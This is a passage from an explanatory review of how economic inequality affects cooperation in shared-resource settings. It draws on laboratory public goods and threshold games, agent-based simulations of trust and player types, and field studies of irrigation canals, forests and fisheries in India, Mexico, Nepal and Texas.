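where a is what each token returns to its giver and k is how strongly the person wants to match the others. Let a = 0.5 and k = 25. If everyone has 20 tokens and expects the others to give 60%, each gives 40%. If the endowments change to 30 and 10, the rich give 30% and the poor 50%. To get the pattern in the data, people must also become more pessimistic. If they now expect only 50% from the others, the rich give 20% and the poor 40%, the same as before.

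Greater inequality affected the gap between rich and poor only after the first round, which suggests that the effect develops as players watch one another. The effect appeared both with and without punishment. But inequality varies mainly between experiments that also differ in other ways, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. No group had a Gini coefficient above 0.51.

*Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* (Hariskos, Neitzel and Sääksvuori, 2023) varied the degree of inequality within a single experiment. The 192 participants, mostly students in Hamburg, played in groups of four. In some groups two players had 25 tokens and two had 15, while in others two had 30 and two had 10. Players earned the larger endowments by doing better at a coding task. Average contributions were 9.0 tokens in the less unequal groups and 5.1 in the more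 unequal ones. The rich players gave 10.2 of their 25 tokens in the less unequal groups, but only 6.3 of their 30 in the more unequal ones.

Two players in each group gave first, and the other two could respond. In the less unequal groups, rich players tended to match the number of tokens the first two had given, while poor players tended to match the share of their endowment. Most of a hundred people who took no part in the game considered equal shares fair. In the more unequal groups, contributions followed no clear rule.

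### Having more, or having more than others

Rich players might give a smaller share simply because they have more tokens. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Resource Inequality on Cooperative Behavior in Social Dilemmas* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2025), pairs of players with 20 tokens each gave 74% of their tokens, while pairs with 40 and 20 gave 55%. But the unequal pairs had 50% more tokens in total, and the number they gave was not significantly different, at 33 a round compared with 29.

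Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and Stoddard (2016), in *Endowment inequality in public goods games*, controlled for a player's own endowment and found that the rich still contributed less when others had less. This accounted for most of the harm that inequality did.

Milam and Monaco's rich harvesters likewise took more when the others were poorer than when everyone was equally rich. In both kinds of game, people seem to cooperate less because they are richer than the others, not because they have a large endowment.

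This effect may occur only when people can see who is rich. Nishi, Shirado and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks*, had 1,462 people play in networks with a starting Gini coefficient of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. According to Florida Tech's *Visibility of Wealth & Social Cooperation*, a short summary of the experiment, players could pay to make others richer and could change their neighbours. In some networks they could see their neighbours' wealth.

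Inequality alone did little harm. When wealth was visible, players cooperated less, had fewer connections and held less total wealth. Networks that started out unequal also became more unequal than they did when wealth was hidden. Rich and poor players reacted differently, and Suchon and Théroude add that the rich tended to defect more when they could see the inequality.

In the pooled data, by contrast, contributions among the unequal groups were about 12 percentage points higher in experiments that let players see one another's endowments. Nishi and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied visibility themselves, while the pooled data compare different experiments. Fishers' boats are usually visible to everyone, so their situation is closer to the networks with visible wealth.

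### More giving in unequal groups

*Individualism* (2025), from the University of Zurich, reports that unequal groups cooperated more than equal ones. The experiment recruited 120 people of 25 nationalities online and put them in groups of four for ten rounds. In equal groups, everyone had 100 tokens. Unequal groups had endowments of 150, 150, 50 and 50, or of 160, 120, 80 and 40, both with a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Equal groups contributed 35.7% of their tokens, while the two kinds of unequal group contributed 51.3% and 51.5%.

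The experiment was designed to test whether players cooperate more when someone else in the group has the same endowment, and it found no sign that they do. Unlike the Beijing experiment, it used linear returns only, equal productivity, and short online sessions with strangers. But other experiments with linear returns and similar inequality found the opposite effect, so these differences don't fully explain the result.

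The equal groups gave unusually little, far less than the 58.6% that Suchon and Théroude found in equal groups, while the unequal groups gave about as much as unequal groups elsewhere. Each condition had only ten groups, and the tests treated all 40 people in a condition as independent. If half of the variation in giving was between groups, the test statistic would fall from about 2.8 to 1.8 and no longer be significant by the usual standard.

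Unequal groups that quickly reduced the inequality in earnings cooperated more in later rounds. The proposed explanation is that the early reduction signalled cohesion and made members identify with the group. But earnings in this game become more equal mainly when the rich give a lot, so groups with generous rich members in the first round may simply have had generous members throughout.

### A stock that can collapse

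Some fish stocks recover from moderate overfishing but collapse if they fall below a critical size. When a stock is far above that size, each fish spared adds a little to later catches, and linear returns are a reasonable approximation. Near the critical size, a small difference in restraint can determine whether any fish are left to catch, and the threshold game is a better model. The advantage of aligned inequality disappeared in that game, so it should not carry over to stocks near the critical size. The theory of Hauser and colleagues also excludes games in which payoffs jump at a threshold.

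The tendency of the rich to give a smaller share is more likely to carry over, since it also appeared in the threshold game, except under aligned inequality.

It is less certain how strongly inequality hinders coordination. Suchon and Théroude list four earlier threshold experiments that compared unequal groups with equal ones. Inequality reduced contributions in the first. In the second, it raised contributions in one version and had no effect in two others. It did not reduce efficiency in the remaining two experiments. All four had Gini coefficients below 0.19, compared with 0.25 in the Beijing pairs, so mild inequality may do little harm.

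Suppose two fishers can catch 36 and 12 tonnes a year, and the stock collapses if they take more than 24 in total. Together they have to leave 24 tonnes that they could have caught, the same problem as in the Beijing game. If each leaves 12, the smaller fisher catches nothing. Early mistakes would harm the fishers more than they harmed the students, because the students started each round with a new fund and many pairs did better later. The students also knew exactly where the threshold was, which fishers rarely do.

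But the fund paid both students the same reward, whereas the owner of more boats usually gains more from a healthy fish stock. If the 40 coins were split in proportion to the players' endowments, the richer one would get 30 and the poorer one 10. The richer player would then give all 24 coins alone if necessary, because that would leave them with 42 coins instead of 36. Giving nothing would therefore no longer be an equilibrium for the two players, as it is when each gets 20. So the harm that inequality did in the threshold game should be most likely to occur with resources that benefit everyone equally, such as a village's drinking water, and least likely in a fishery where the largest owner lands most of the later catch.

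## Simulations fitted to laboratory data: beliefs, trust and player types

An experimenter can give one player more tokens than another, but can't assign trust, generosity or knowledge of how fast fish breed. Players bring these with them, and differences in them may explain why groups in identical situations behave so differently. One way to study this is to simulate groups with different mixtures of player types and find the mixture that behaves most like the real groups. Wang and colleagues did this for their public goods games. Shared resources are harder to simulate this way because the stock changes in response to what everybody takes.

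### From data to agents

The modeller first decides what the simulation has to reproduce. One pattern is rarely enough, because many wrong models can match it by accident. Janssen, Lee and Radtke (2009), in *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Commons Dilemma Experiments*, identified three patterns in an experiment where people harvested a resource spread over a landscape. Neither agents that walked at random nor agents that harvested greedily matched these patterns.

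The modeller then writes rules that leave some numbers open, such as how strongly an agent reacts to someone else's large harvest. A computer searches for the numbers that bring the simulation closest to the data, using a score to measure the fit. If real groups harvested 400 tokens and simulated groups 360, the error is 10%, and a simple score would be 0.9. With eight such numbers, there are too many combinations to try them all, so researchers often use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring combinations, mixes them, changes them slightly and scores the results again.

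A score means little until the modeller compares it with the scores of rival rules, and these comparisons often end in a near tie. In *Comparing agent-based models on experimental data of irrigation games*, Baggio and Janssen (2013) found that a simple mix of random, selfish and altruistic agents did not do much worse than their best models. In *Using Agent-Based Models to Compare Behavioral Theories on Experimental Data*, Janssen and Baggio (2017) tested several theories of behaviour on 44 groups, and none clearly outperformed the others. In *Evolutionary Model Discovery of Human Behavioral Factors Driving Decision-Making in Irrigation Experiments*, Miranda, Garibay and Baggio (2023) used a computer to assemble the rules. Its best rules for how much players contribute to a canal fitted better than the ones researchers had written. They typically combined some randomness with concern for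 other players and for one's relative income.

Epstein (2023) argues in *Inverse Generative Social Science* that a set of rules that fits the data is only a candidate explanation, because quite different rules may produce the same pattern. Researchers need new data about individuals or a new experiment to choose between the rules. A failure to fit is easier to interpret. If selfish agents can't reproduce what people did with any parameter values the modeller tries, selfishness alone doesn't explain their behaviour.

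A simulation can also resemble a group of people even if its individual members don't behave like people. *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2025) compared six simulated populations with real players. One population came closest to the real players on the Gini coefficient and on all the measures combined, but none of the six matched how consistently people allocated their tokens from round to round.

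### A field of tokens

Janssen, DeCaro and Lee (2022), in *An Agent-Based Model of the Interaction between Inequality, Trust, and Communication*, fitted agents to an experiment they had published a year earlier. In 41 groups of four, each player used the arrow keys to move a figure around a grid of 26 by 26 cells and pressed the space bar to pick up tokens worth 2 cents each. At the start of each four-minute round, 169 of the 676 cells held a token. An empty cell could grow a new token only if at least one of its eight neighbours held one, and growth was more likely the more of them did. A bare field therefore never recovered, a full one had no room for growth, and the field grew fastest when the tokens formed a checkerboard. Players could see one another's figures and scores.

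Groups played three rounds in silence, three in which they could chat before and during the round, and three more in silence. In the first three rounds, they took 74% of their harvest in the first minute and soon stripped the field. From the fourth round on, they took about 21% in the first minute and 40% in the last, when there was no longer any point in saving tokens. This restraint weakened only a little in the final silent rounds.

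Everyone started with the same opportunities, so inequality here means unequal harvests. The players rated their trust in the others from 1 to 7 after rounds 3 and 6. After round 3, people who had ended round 1 with a small share of the tokens trusted the others less, while the group's Gini coefficient made no detectable difference. After round 6, however, trust was 0.6 points lower for each 0.1 increase in the Gini coefficient, and about one point higher for every 40 extra tokens the group had harvested. Perhaps an unequal harvest damages trust more once people have talked, because it then looks like a broken promise.

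### How trust changes in the simulation

Janssen and colleagues gave most of their agents a level of trust, T, between 0 and 1. Such an agent walks towards the nearest token. Ten times a second, if it is standing on one, it picks it up with probability

p(1 − αT)

where p is the probability for an agent with no trust at all and α is the strength of the effect of trust. Trusting agents also walk more slowly. Every second, the agent compares its harvest with those of the other three and loses some trust:

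new T = old T − τ × (average gap between its harvest and theirs)

At the start of rounds 4, 5 and 6, after the chat, trust also rises by θ(1 − T), so a large θ brings trust close to 1 whatever its previous value.

In Janssen and colleagues' basic model, the best-fitting values were p = 0.38, α = 0.97, τ = 0.00009 and θ = 0.93, with a starting trust of 0.35. With these values, an average gap of 20 tokens lowers trust by 0.0018 a second, or 0.11 a minute. If an agent's trust has fallen to 0.1 after three silent rounds, it picks up a token it is standing on with a probability of 34% at each check. The chat then raises its trust to 0.94, which lowers the probability to about 3.5%.

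The simulated harvests don't depend on trust alone, however. In rounds 4 to 9, agents also leave alone any token with too few neighbours, and about a minute before the end they start taking everything they can reach. Real groups agreed on such plans in the chat, but the modellers wrote them into the rules for those rounds. The simulation can therefore show that talking and these plans together are enough to produce the later harvests, but not how talking leads to a plan.

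In the trust equation, being ahead of the others reduces an agent's trust as much as being behind by the same amount. Suppose three agents have 40 tokens each and the fourth has 80. The leader's average gap is 40 and everyone else's is 13.3, so the leader loses trust three times as fast and starts harvesting more eagerly. This is hard to reconcile with the survey after round 3, in which people who had received a larger share in round 1 trusted the others more. The equation might be more realistic if only falling behind reduced trust.

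The agents also walk at different speeds, as the players did. A faster agent may get ahead without being greedier, but the others still trust it less. Differences in skill can thus damage cooperation because others mistake them for greed. A bigger boat would presumably have the same effect if other fishers compared only their catches.

### Three possible populations

Janssen and colleagues first simulated two extreme populations. Altruists, who wait 150 seconds before they start harvesting, collected 421.5 tokens per group per round. Selfish agents collected 201.2 and emptied the field in about a minute. The researchers then searched for the mixture that came closest to the real groups. They scored each mixture by averaging its fit to the number of tokens harvested in each round and its fit to the number left on the field every five seconds. Each evaluation took 11,070 simulated rounds.

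| Population | Selfish | Altruists | Conditional cooperators | Fit (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 76% | 24% | – | 0.507 |
| Three types | 16% | 9% | 75% | 0.842 |
| Four types | 6% | 5% | 52% wary, 37% trusting | 0.857 |

The conditional cooperators are the agents whose trust rises and falls. Splitting them into a wary type (starting trust 0.08) and a trusting type (0.85) improves the fit only slightly. The wary agents also react about four times as strongly to inequality. Janssen and colleagues think the small improvement may not justify the extra parameters. The simpler version with three types already reproduces the early race, the recovery after the chat and the slow decline at the end.

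The overall mix of player types is more certain than the exact percentages. A population of only conditional cooperators scores 0.766, and one with 10% selfish agents and 10% altruists scores 0.803. But the score falls to 0.495 when 30% are altruists and nobody is selfish. So the data point to a large majority of conditional cooperators, with a few selfish agents and altruists.

Janssen and colleagues also conclude that the results can't be explained without inequality, trust and communication. Their comparison supports this for the three factors together, but it doesn't show which reactions matter, because the agents in the rejected two-type population don't react to anything. A fairer test of inequality would use a population that responds to the chat but ignores unequal harvests, and none of the three populations in the table does that. The model fits well only when τ is near the low end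 of its range, so it's unclear how much worse the fit would be with τ at zero. The score also doesn't compare the agents' trust with the trust that players reported in the survey.

In one check, the modellers compared their model with an experiment not used in the fitting, where players could see only five cells in each direction and had to walk around to find out what the others were doing. When the modellers limited their agents' sight in the same way, the field lasted longer in the silent rounds, because agents rarely saw how unequal the harvests were. After the chat, limited sight made it harder for a group to do very well. Janssen and colleagues report that these results broadly agree with the experiment. The results also agree with the networks of Nishi and colleagues, where visible wealth reduced cooperation.

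### Sorting the players

A modeller can also work out the player types from people's choices before running any simulation. Van Klingeren (2022) does this in *Using player types to understand cooperative behaviour under economic and sociocultural heterogeneity*, using the 344 people from her lake experiment in Oxford and Utrecht and 144 students from a new version in India. The Indian version kept the same endowments, but the social divide was between students from Mumbai and Bangalore instead of between admirers of Klee and Kandinsky. She compared the first 30 periods.

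Van Klingeren estimated a line for each person that relates their fishing effort to the average effort of the other three in the previous period. Someone with a baseline of 12 and a slope of 0.6 would use 30 units of effort if the others had averaged 30, and 36 if they had averaged 40. People with a baseline above the sustainable 30 units count as free-riders (her word for defectors). Those with a lower baseline and a positive slope are conditional cooperators. Neutral cooperators use around 30 units or fewer, whatever the others do. Because the estimates are uncertain, she drew each person's line 100 times with random errors, and classified people close to the borders between types as neutral cooperators.

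| | Free-riders | Conditional cooperators | Neutral cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and the Netherlands | 23% | 50% | 26% |
| India | 35% | 31% | 35% |

The damage free-riders do depends on the other players' types as well as on the number of free-riders. Van Klingeren's simulated conditional cooperators start at 30 units and then copy the others' previous average. Suppose three of them share a lake of 600 fish with a free-rider who always uses 50 units. The conditional cooperators each use 30 units in the first period, 36.7 in the second and 41.1 in the third, and soon all four players are close to 50. After ten periods, 148 fish remain. If the other three are neutral cooperators, they stay at 30 units, and 392 fish remain.

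When endowments are unequal, the number of fish left depends on which player free-rides. With three neutral cooperators and a free-rider who uses all of their units, 486 fish remain after ten periods if the free-rider has 40 units, but only 315 if the free-rider has 60.

### When inequality feels unfair

The Indian results only partly match the European ones. Groups with unequal endowments and no social divide again kept more fish than equal groups. In the combined treatment, where both richer players came from one side of the divide, European groups had kept the fewest fish, but in India such groups did better than equal ones.

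Van Klingeren attributes this to perceived fairness. European players in the combined treatment rated their treatment as less fair than players in equal groups did (the odds of a higher rating were 0.44 times as large), but Indian players did not. She suggests that students from two rival cities who attend the same university still have a lot in common, so dividing them into rich Mumbai and poor Bangalore groups, or the reverse, caused less resentment than the artificial division between admirers of different painters.

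The player types fit this account. In Europe, the combined treatment had the largest share of free-riders, 33%. The Indian groups in the same treatment had a similar share, but half of their players were neutral cooperators, about twice the European share, and only 16% were conditional cooperators. Fewer Indian players therefore responded to the free-riders by overfishing too.

But another of her results weakens the fairness explanation. In India, players with unequal endowments and no social divide also felt less fairly treated (odds of 0.41, p = 0.053), yet their groups still conserved more fish than equal groups. The players also rated fairness after the game, so its outcome could have biased their ratings. In the European experiment, players' answers about trust depended on how much they had earned and not on the treatment. The Indian treatments had only nine groups each, and the players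 were seven years younger on average than the European players and had fewer exercises to build loyalty to their side. It is a reasonable hypothesis that inequality along a social divide does harm when people resent it, but testing it would take an experiment that varies perceived fairness.

### Testing the types in a simulation

Van Klingeren then ran 5,000 simulated games for each treatment, with free-riders, conditional cooperators and neutral cooperators in the proportions she had found. Her score is the product of four others, for the stock, effort, change in effort and profit. Four scores of 0.92 give a product of only 0.72, so her numbers look low beside Janssen and colleagues' 0.842, but the two can't be compared.

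The mixed populations scored between 0.69 and 0.75 in Europe, while populations of a single type, or of agents who chose at random, scored about 0.4. Nearly all of this advantage came from matching the stock and the profits better. All the models did equally well on the change in effort, and neutral cooperators alone matched the average effort about as well as the mixture. In the Indian groups where wealth and city coincided, neutral cooperators alone scored higher than the mixture (0.684 compared with 0.578).

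The simulation reproduced the large differences between treatments, including the poor result of the combined treatment in Europe, but not the small ones, such as the lead of European groups with unequal endowments alone. Van Klingeren points out that the small differences may be due to chance.

The simulation takes its proportions of player types from the same people whose behaviour it reproduces, so a good match is weaker evidence than it would be for new groups. It shows that three simple types are enough to summarise what happened, but not why inequality produced more free-riders in one treatment than in another, because the simulation doesn't include opinions about fairness or division into camps. The types may also be less fixed than they appear. If the treatment changes how many conditional cooperators there are, then people's type depends partly on the situation.

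### Agreeing on the wrong harvest

Players in the lake experiment knew from the instructions that 30 units each was sustainable. Real harvesters have to estimate how much they can take, and groups that have to find the best harvest themselves often fail. In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures*, Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues (2020) asked 31 groups in China and Spain to harvest a virtual forest, and only one group in each country settled at the largest harvest the forest could sustain.

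Some such failures happen in groups that cooperate well. *Cooperation Is Not Enough* (Schill, Wijermans and colleagues, 2016) starts from an experiment in which 19 groups of four shared a stock of at most 50 units for 14 rounds and could talk face to face. The stock grew fastest, by 9 units a round, when a group left 25 to 29 units, so the best plan was to take 25 units in the first round and 9 in each later one. In nine groups, everybody kept to the agreed harvest and shared it equally in every round. Yet some of these groups took too much, others took too little, and no group followed the best plan throughout. All the players had seen a graph of how the stock grows, but not all could work out the best harvest from it.

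Schill and colleagues explain this with agents who differ in what they believe, how confident they are and how willing they are to speak. The group's target is the average of the stock sizes that members recommend, weighted by each member's confidence. Unsure members may then move their beliefs towards the target. Confidence rises when the stock turns out as expected and falls when it doesn't.

For example, suppose the stock grows by 9 units when the group leaves 25 to 29, and by 2 units less for each step of five units away from that range. Four fishers start with 50 units. Ana correctly believes that they should leave 27, but her confidence is only 0.2. Ben believes that 12 is plenty, with a confidence of 0.8. The other two say nothing. The group's target is

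(0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 12) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 15

They take 35 units, share them equally and leave 15. The stock then grows by 5 units a round, and they take those 5. After 14 rounds they have harvested 100 units, compared with 142 under the best plan.

| Ana's belief (confidence) | Ben's belief (confidence) | Stock they leave | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (0.2) | 12 (0.8) | 15 | 100 |
| 27 (0.8) | 12 (0.2) | 24 | 117 |
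| 27 (0.2) | 45 (0.8) | 41.4 | 48 |

Nobody cheats in any of these groups, and all the harvests are equal. The average belief is the same in the first two rows, so they differ only because of who is confident. In the third row, Ben is too cautious and the group harvests less than half of what it could, though it leaves a large stock behind.

The mistake can also reinforce itself. Everyone in the first group keeps the agreement, so the stock returns to 20 units before each harvest, as they expected, and Ben becomes more confident that he was right. Ana is unsure, so she is more likely than Ben to change her mind. In the simulations, uninformed members gained confidence in this way and slowly lowered the group's target.

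One well-informed, confident member brought a group close to the best harvest if the other three spoke up but were unsure of themselves. A second informed member brought it closer still. Most of the benefit disappeared when another speaker was equally confident but wrong. The group did worst when the informed speaker was unsure and the uninformed one was confident, as in the example with Ana and Ben. Uncertainty about the resource can therefore help a group by making its members willing to learn, but only if someone knows the answer and says it.

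The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the other two simulations. Schill and colleagues ran 6,480 combinations of starting values and, without calculating a score for the match, checked that the results included the same kinds of groups as the experiment. These were both cooperative and uncooperative, with too much harvesting, too little and the right amount. With so many combinations, it isn't surprising that each kind appeared at least once. They call their explanation one possibility and plan to test others.

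All agents in the simulated groups have the same claim to the harvest, so wealth plays no part. In a village, the most confident speaker may be the largest landowner, and the group's harvest would then depend on how well that person understands the resource. A poor fisher who goes out every day may know more about the stock but have less influence.

Differences in belief can also create inequality where there was none. When Schill and colleagues lowered their agents' maximum initial trust from 0.94 to 0.8, cooperation broke down in two of their seven kinds of group. In both, a confident, informed member had persuaded the group to hold back, while silent members still believed that a larger harvest was safe. With less trust in the others, the silent members harvested what they thought was reasonable. The stock was hardly affected, but harvests became unequal.

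## Evidence from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems

Field researchers can't choose how unequal a village's farms are, so they compare places that already differ in inequality and use statistics to control for other differences, such as group size or distance to a town. One unequal village with a clean canal may be an exception, so Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson review surveys that each cover dozens of irrigation systems. They compare the direction of the surveys' results rather than their size, because each survey controlled for different factors.

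### Canals in India and Mexico

In *Water Community* (2000), Pranab Bardhan reports on his survey of 48 irrigated areas in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, each in a different village. Half got their water from canal systems and half from tanks, which are small reservoirs. On average, 53 households shared the water in each area, with a little over a third of a hectare per household. He found less cooperation where landholding was more unequal and where villages had better connections to towns and markets. Small, socially similar groups and groups with water guards cooperated more.

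Villages where irrigated land was distributed more unequally, as measured by the Gini coefficient, kept their channels in worse condition, but their farmers did not break the water rules significantly more often. Disputes over water were most common where inequality was moderate. The village elite broke the rules more often than other farmers unless they had written the rules themselves. Farmers followed the rules most consistently where the whole village had helped to write them.

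Dayton-Johnson (1999), in *Irrigation organization in Mexican unidades de riego*, surveyed 54 farmer-run systems in Guanajuato, where the average system had 123 households with 3.3 hectares each. Dayton-Johnson (2000), in *Determinants of collective action on the local commons*, then analysed three signs of upkeep: how well the canal banks kept their shape, the condition of the field intakes, and the control of leaks.

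Land inequality affected the upkeep of irrigation systems in two opposite ways. Some systems gave every farmer an equal share of water, while others divided it in proportion to land. Systems with more unequal landholdings more often chose proportional shares, presumably because large landowners pressed for them, and systems with proportional shares were in worse repair. Among systems with the same rule, however, high inequality tended to go with better upkeep. The net effect on upkeep was negative.

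Suppose a rise in inequality improves upkeep by 2 points under either rule but also makes proportional shares 50 percentage points more likely. If proportional shares lower upkeep by 6 points, this shift lowers average upkeep by 3 points, so the full effect of the rise in inequality is a loss of 1 point. A researcher who compared only villages with the same rule would find a gain of 2 points and conclude that inequality helps.

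Unequal Indian villages also tended to choose a proportional rule, but theirs divided maintenance work in proportion to land, so large landowners had to contribute more. The Mexican rule instead let large landowners take more. The Indian rule was associated with better cooperation.

Poor upkeep is unlikely to have caused the inequality in Guanajuato, because Mexico's agrarian reform had frozen the distribution of land.

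### Income and position along the canal

Income is a less reliable measure for this purpose because bad management can widen income gaps, just as income gaps can lead to bad management. When a canal leaks, or farmers near the source take too much water, those at the far end have poor harvests.

Shui Yan Tang, a political scientist who worked with Ostrom, compared published studies of 47 irrigation systems in 15 countries. He could judge income differences within only 27 of them. Rule-following and upkeep were good in eight of the nine systems with small differences (89%), nine of the twelve with moderate ones (75%) and one of the six with large ones (17%). Tang warned against inferring much from these figures.

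Wai Fung Lam compared 127 irrigation systems in Nepal, using income to measure inequality. Systems with large income differences delivered water less well and produced smaller harvests, but their canals were in no worse physical condition.

Position along the canal also matters. Some of the systems in Tang's collection had a disadvantaged group, such as farmers at the tail end. Fewer than a third of these systems performed well, compared with most of the systems that had no such group. In Nepal, systems with modern dams and gates at the source performed worse than systems without them. Lam thinks the new structures strengthened the bargaining position of farmers near the source.

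Wealth and position on the canal can also offset each other. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson mention a Nepali system where the richer farmers are at the tail end of the canal. It is in better repair than systems where the tail-end farmers are poorer. Rich farmers at the tail end have the means to maintain the canal and a reason to do so, because they get water only if the whole canal works. A survey that records only how unequal the farms are would miss this effect.

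### Forests

In *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action*, Varughese and Ostrom (2001) studied 18 groups of forest users in Nepal and found that differences among members did not strongly predict how much the group did together. Groups with larger wealth gaps were slightly less active. Some groups dealt with their differences by creating several kinds of membership, each with its own rights and duties. Varughese and Ostrom argue that good rules can overcome heterogeneity if the people who control the rules benefit from improving them.

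Inequality had less favourable effects in two studies from the Indian Himalayas. Bardhan and colleagues report that Somanathan and co-workers found better pine forest conservation in villages with more equal land ownership. *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, which covers 54 forest communities in Himachal Pradesh, concludes that very large wealth differences can reduce cooperation. Cooperation also suffered when the people most able to contribute were not those with the most incentive to do so, much as it did in the public goods games where the richer player was less productive.

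The clearest evidence that inequality can protect a forest comes from Mexico, where about 80% of the forest is common property. Much of it belongs to ejidos, communities whose members farm private parcels and share the remaining land. In *An exploration of the positive effect of inequality on common property forests*, Alix-Garcia starts from her earlier analysis of forest loss in 318 ejidos between 1994 and 2000. The average loss was 234 hectares, and an ejido with a Gini coefficient for land one standard deviation (0.18) higher lost nearly 60 hectares less. The confidence interval around the main estimate implies a saving of 13 to 96 hectares.

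Her explanation is that farmers clear forest to use with something they own, such as cattle or seed. A household with more cattle wants more pasture, but each additional animal adds less cleared land than the one before. Suppose a household clears as many hectares as the square root of its number of cattle. Two households with 25 cattle each clear 5 hectares each, or 10 in total. If one has 49 and the other has 1, they clear 7 and 1, or 8 in total. Less forest is cleared in the unequal case because the poorer household has too few cattle to use more land, not because anyone is holding back for the good of the group.

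To test this, Alix-Garcia used a 2002 survey of 350 ejidos in which one informant per ejido described up to 50 households. In an ejido with average inequality, a household one standard deviation higher in the land ranking was only 1 percentage point more likely to use the commons. In the most unequal ejido, with a Gini of 0.84, the difference was 6 points. As the theory predicts, the poor used the commons less than the rich mainly where land was very unequal.

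The survey did not record how much forest each household cleared, so use of the commons is a rough substitute. In ejidos that lost no forest, about 48% of households used the commons, compared with 49% in ejidos that lost 200 hectares or more. The evidence that inequality was associated with less forest loss is therefore stronger than the evidence for why.

Alix-Garcia also considers whether rich members kept the poor out of the forest. She thinks this unlikely, because members with small parcels gained the most land when ejidos divided up part of their commons in the 1990s, but she acknowledges that the influence of the rich may still play some part. As in the Guanajuato canals, the inequality came first, since most ejidos had set their parcels decades earlier, although some had since adjusted them informally.

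### Upkeep and restraint

The model by Bardhan and colleagues predicts both the canal and the forest results, though they seem to conflict. Unequal landholding reduces what people take from a commons, which helps a forest because less of it is cleared. With diminishing returns, it also reduces the work people put in, as long as everyone takes part, and a canal suffers when it gets less maintenance. If the numbers in the square-root example stand for land and days of work, the two farmers do 10 days of canal maintenance when their farms are equal and 8 when they are not.

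Research in Nepal's Chitwan District also suggests that wealth gaps may have opposite effects on irrigation systems and forests. But the type of resource alone does not determine the effect. People may need to guard or replant a forest, which is more like maintaining a canal, and this could explain why equality seems to help in the Himalayas. The Mexican household data leave out ejidos that organise their own timber production, where joint management matters most.

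The evidence on outside income is split in the same way. People with other work may do less harm to a resource, but they may also do less to look after it. Indian villages with better links to towns had worse canals, and among 46 irrigation systems in the Philippines, those with more non-farming households were less likely to take turns with water or to monitor their rules. In Mexico, however, households with income from outside farming were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to use the commons.

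But the rich don't always use a resource less when they have alternatives. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson cite research from Mali and Mauritania, where the owners of large herds, who often live elsewhere, showed much less interest than small herders in local agreements to prevent overgrazing. In western Rajasthan, large landowners who could grow or buy fodder lost interest in preserving the remaining common pasture. These cases contradict Olson's idea that the wealthiest members will do the most for the group, because owners of large herds are not tied to one pasture.

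Clean canals are evidence that irrigators contribute to maintenance, but they don't show whether irrigators limit how much water they take. To find out whether inequality weakens restraint, researchers have to measure the state of the resource or the harvest itself, as Baland and co-workers do in their research on inequality and firewood collection in Nepal.

### Quotas for shrimp fishers

A group often has to agree on a rule before it can restrain harvests. In 1982, the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap published an account of shrimp fishing in Texas that explains why this can fail. Some fishers caught far more than others because they knew how fast to trawl, how to set their gear and where to find the shrimp. The tailored quotas mentioned earlier would have been too hard to monitor and enforce, as would payments between fishers to compensate those who lost out, so only equal quotas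 were left.

Suppose a skilled fisher lands 90 tonnes of shrimp a year and a less skilled one lands 30, and each tonne brings a profit of $1,000. If they limited the total to 100 tonnes and let the stock recover, shrimp would be cheaper to catch and the profit might rise to $1,500 a tonne. The table assumes that both can fill their quotas.

| | Skilled fisher's profit | Less skilled fisher's profit |
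|---|---|---|
| No quotas | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| 50 tonnes each | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 75 and 25 tonnes | $112,500 | $37,500 |
| 50 tonnes each, and the less skilled fisher pays the other $25,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Equal quotas raise total profit from $120,000 to $150,000, but the skilled fisher loses $15,000 and will oppose them. Both fishers would accept either of the last two arrangements, but Johnson and Libecap considered those impractical.

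The Nepali forest groups with several kinds of membership avoided this problem. Tailored rules may be easier to enforce in a forest, where a group can see who brings out wood, than at sea, where fishers can hardly watch one another's nets. The Texas account concerns skill rather than wealth, and we can't tell from a single fishery how often such disagreements prevent a rule.

### Ostrom's collection of case studies

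Ostrom and her colleagues coded hundreds of details from published case studies into a database that allows comparison across many fisheries. Van Klingeren (2021) reanalysed the database with the sociologist Nan Dirk de Graaf in *Measuring the Effect of Heterogeneity and Trust on Cooperation in Common-Pool Resources*, using 32 fisheries and 50 irrigation systems in 29 countries. Some cases cover more than one period, so there are 92 observations, all from before 1990.

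The researchers rated success by the quality of the fish or water and by the balance between what people took and what was available. They measured inequality by whether family incomes varied little, moderately or a lot. The income measure was missing from 58 of the 123 records, so they predicted the missing values from the rest of the data and repeated the analysis on 100 completed versions of the dataset.

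Inequality had no reliable direct effect on either measure of success. But each step up in income differences was associated with trust 0.32 points lower on a scale from 0 to 2, and each extra point of trust was associated with a balance 0.54 points better on a scale from 0 to 4. In irrigation systems, each step up in inequality was estimated to worsen the balance by 0.2 points through lower trust. This effect is small, and an indirect effect of inequality appeared in only three of six checks.

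In van Klingeren's lake experiment, by contrast, there was no evidence that inequality lowered trust. Players drew their endowments in a laboratory, while neighbours in a fishing village may have known for years who is rich and why. A shortage may also destroy trust, so it is uncertain whether the shortage or the distrust comes first. Van Klingeren and de Graaf argue that the effect runs mainly from trust to success, citing experiments in which more trusting people cooperate more.

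Tang helped build the same database, so his irrigation cases probably overlap with these. His percentages and the reanalysis therefore should not count as two independent tests.

### Commons that no longer exist

Most of these studies include only resources that people were still managing when a researcher arrived, which can hide an effect of inequality. For example, if 100 equal villages and 100 unequal ones try to set up organisations to run a canal, 80 of the equal villages might succeed but only 40 of the unequal ones. If three-quarters of the organisations in each group then keep their canals in good repair, a researcher who visits all 120 will find no connection between inequality and upkeep, even though inequality halved a village's chance of having an organisation.

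Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson suspect this kind of bias in Tang's evidence on social and cultural divisions. Divided groups sometimes performed well when they ran their own irrigation systems, but always performed badly when a government agency ran them. Farmers may manage division better than officials do, or the divided groups that did worst may have lost their own systems before anyone could study them, while an agency keeps a badly run canal open.

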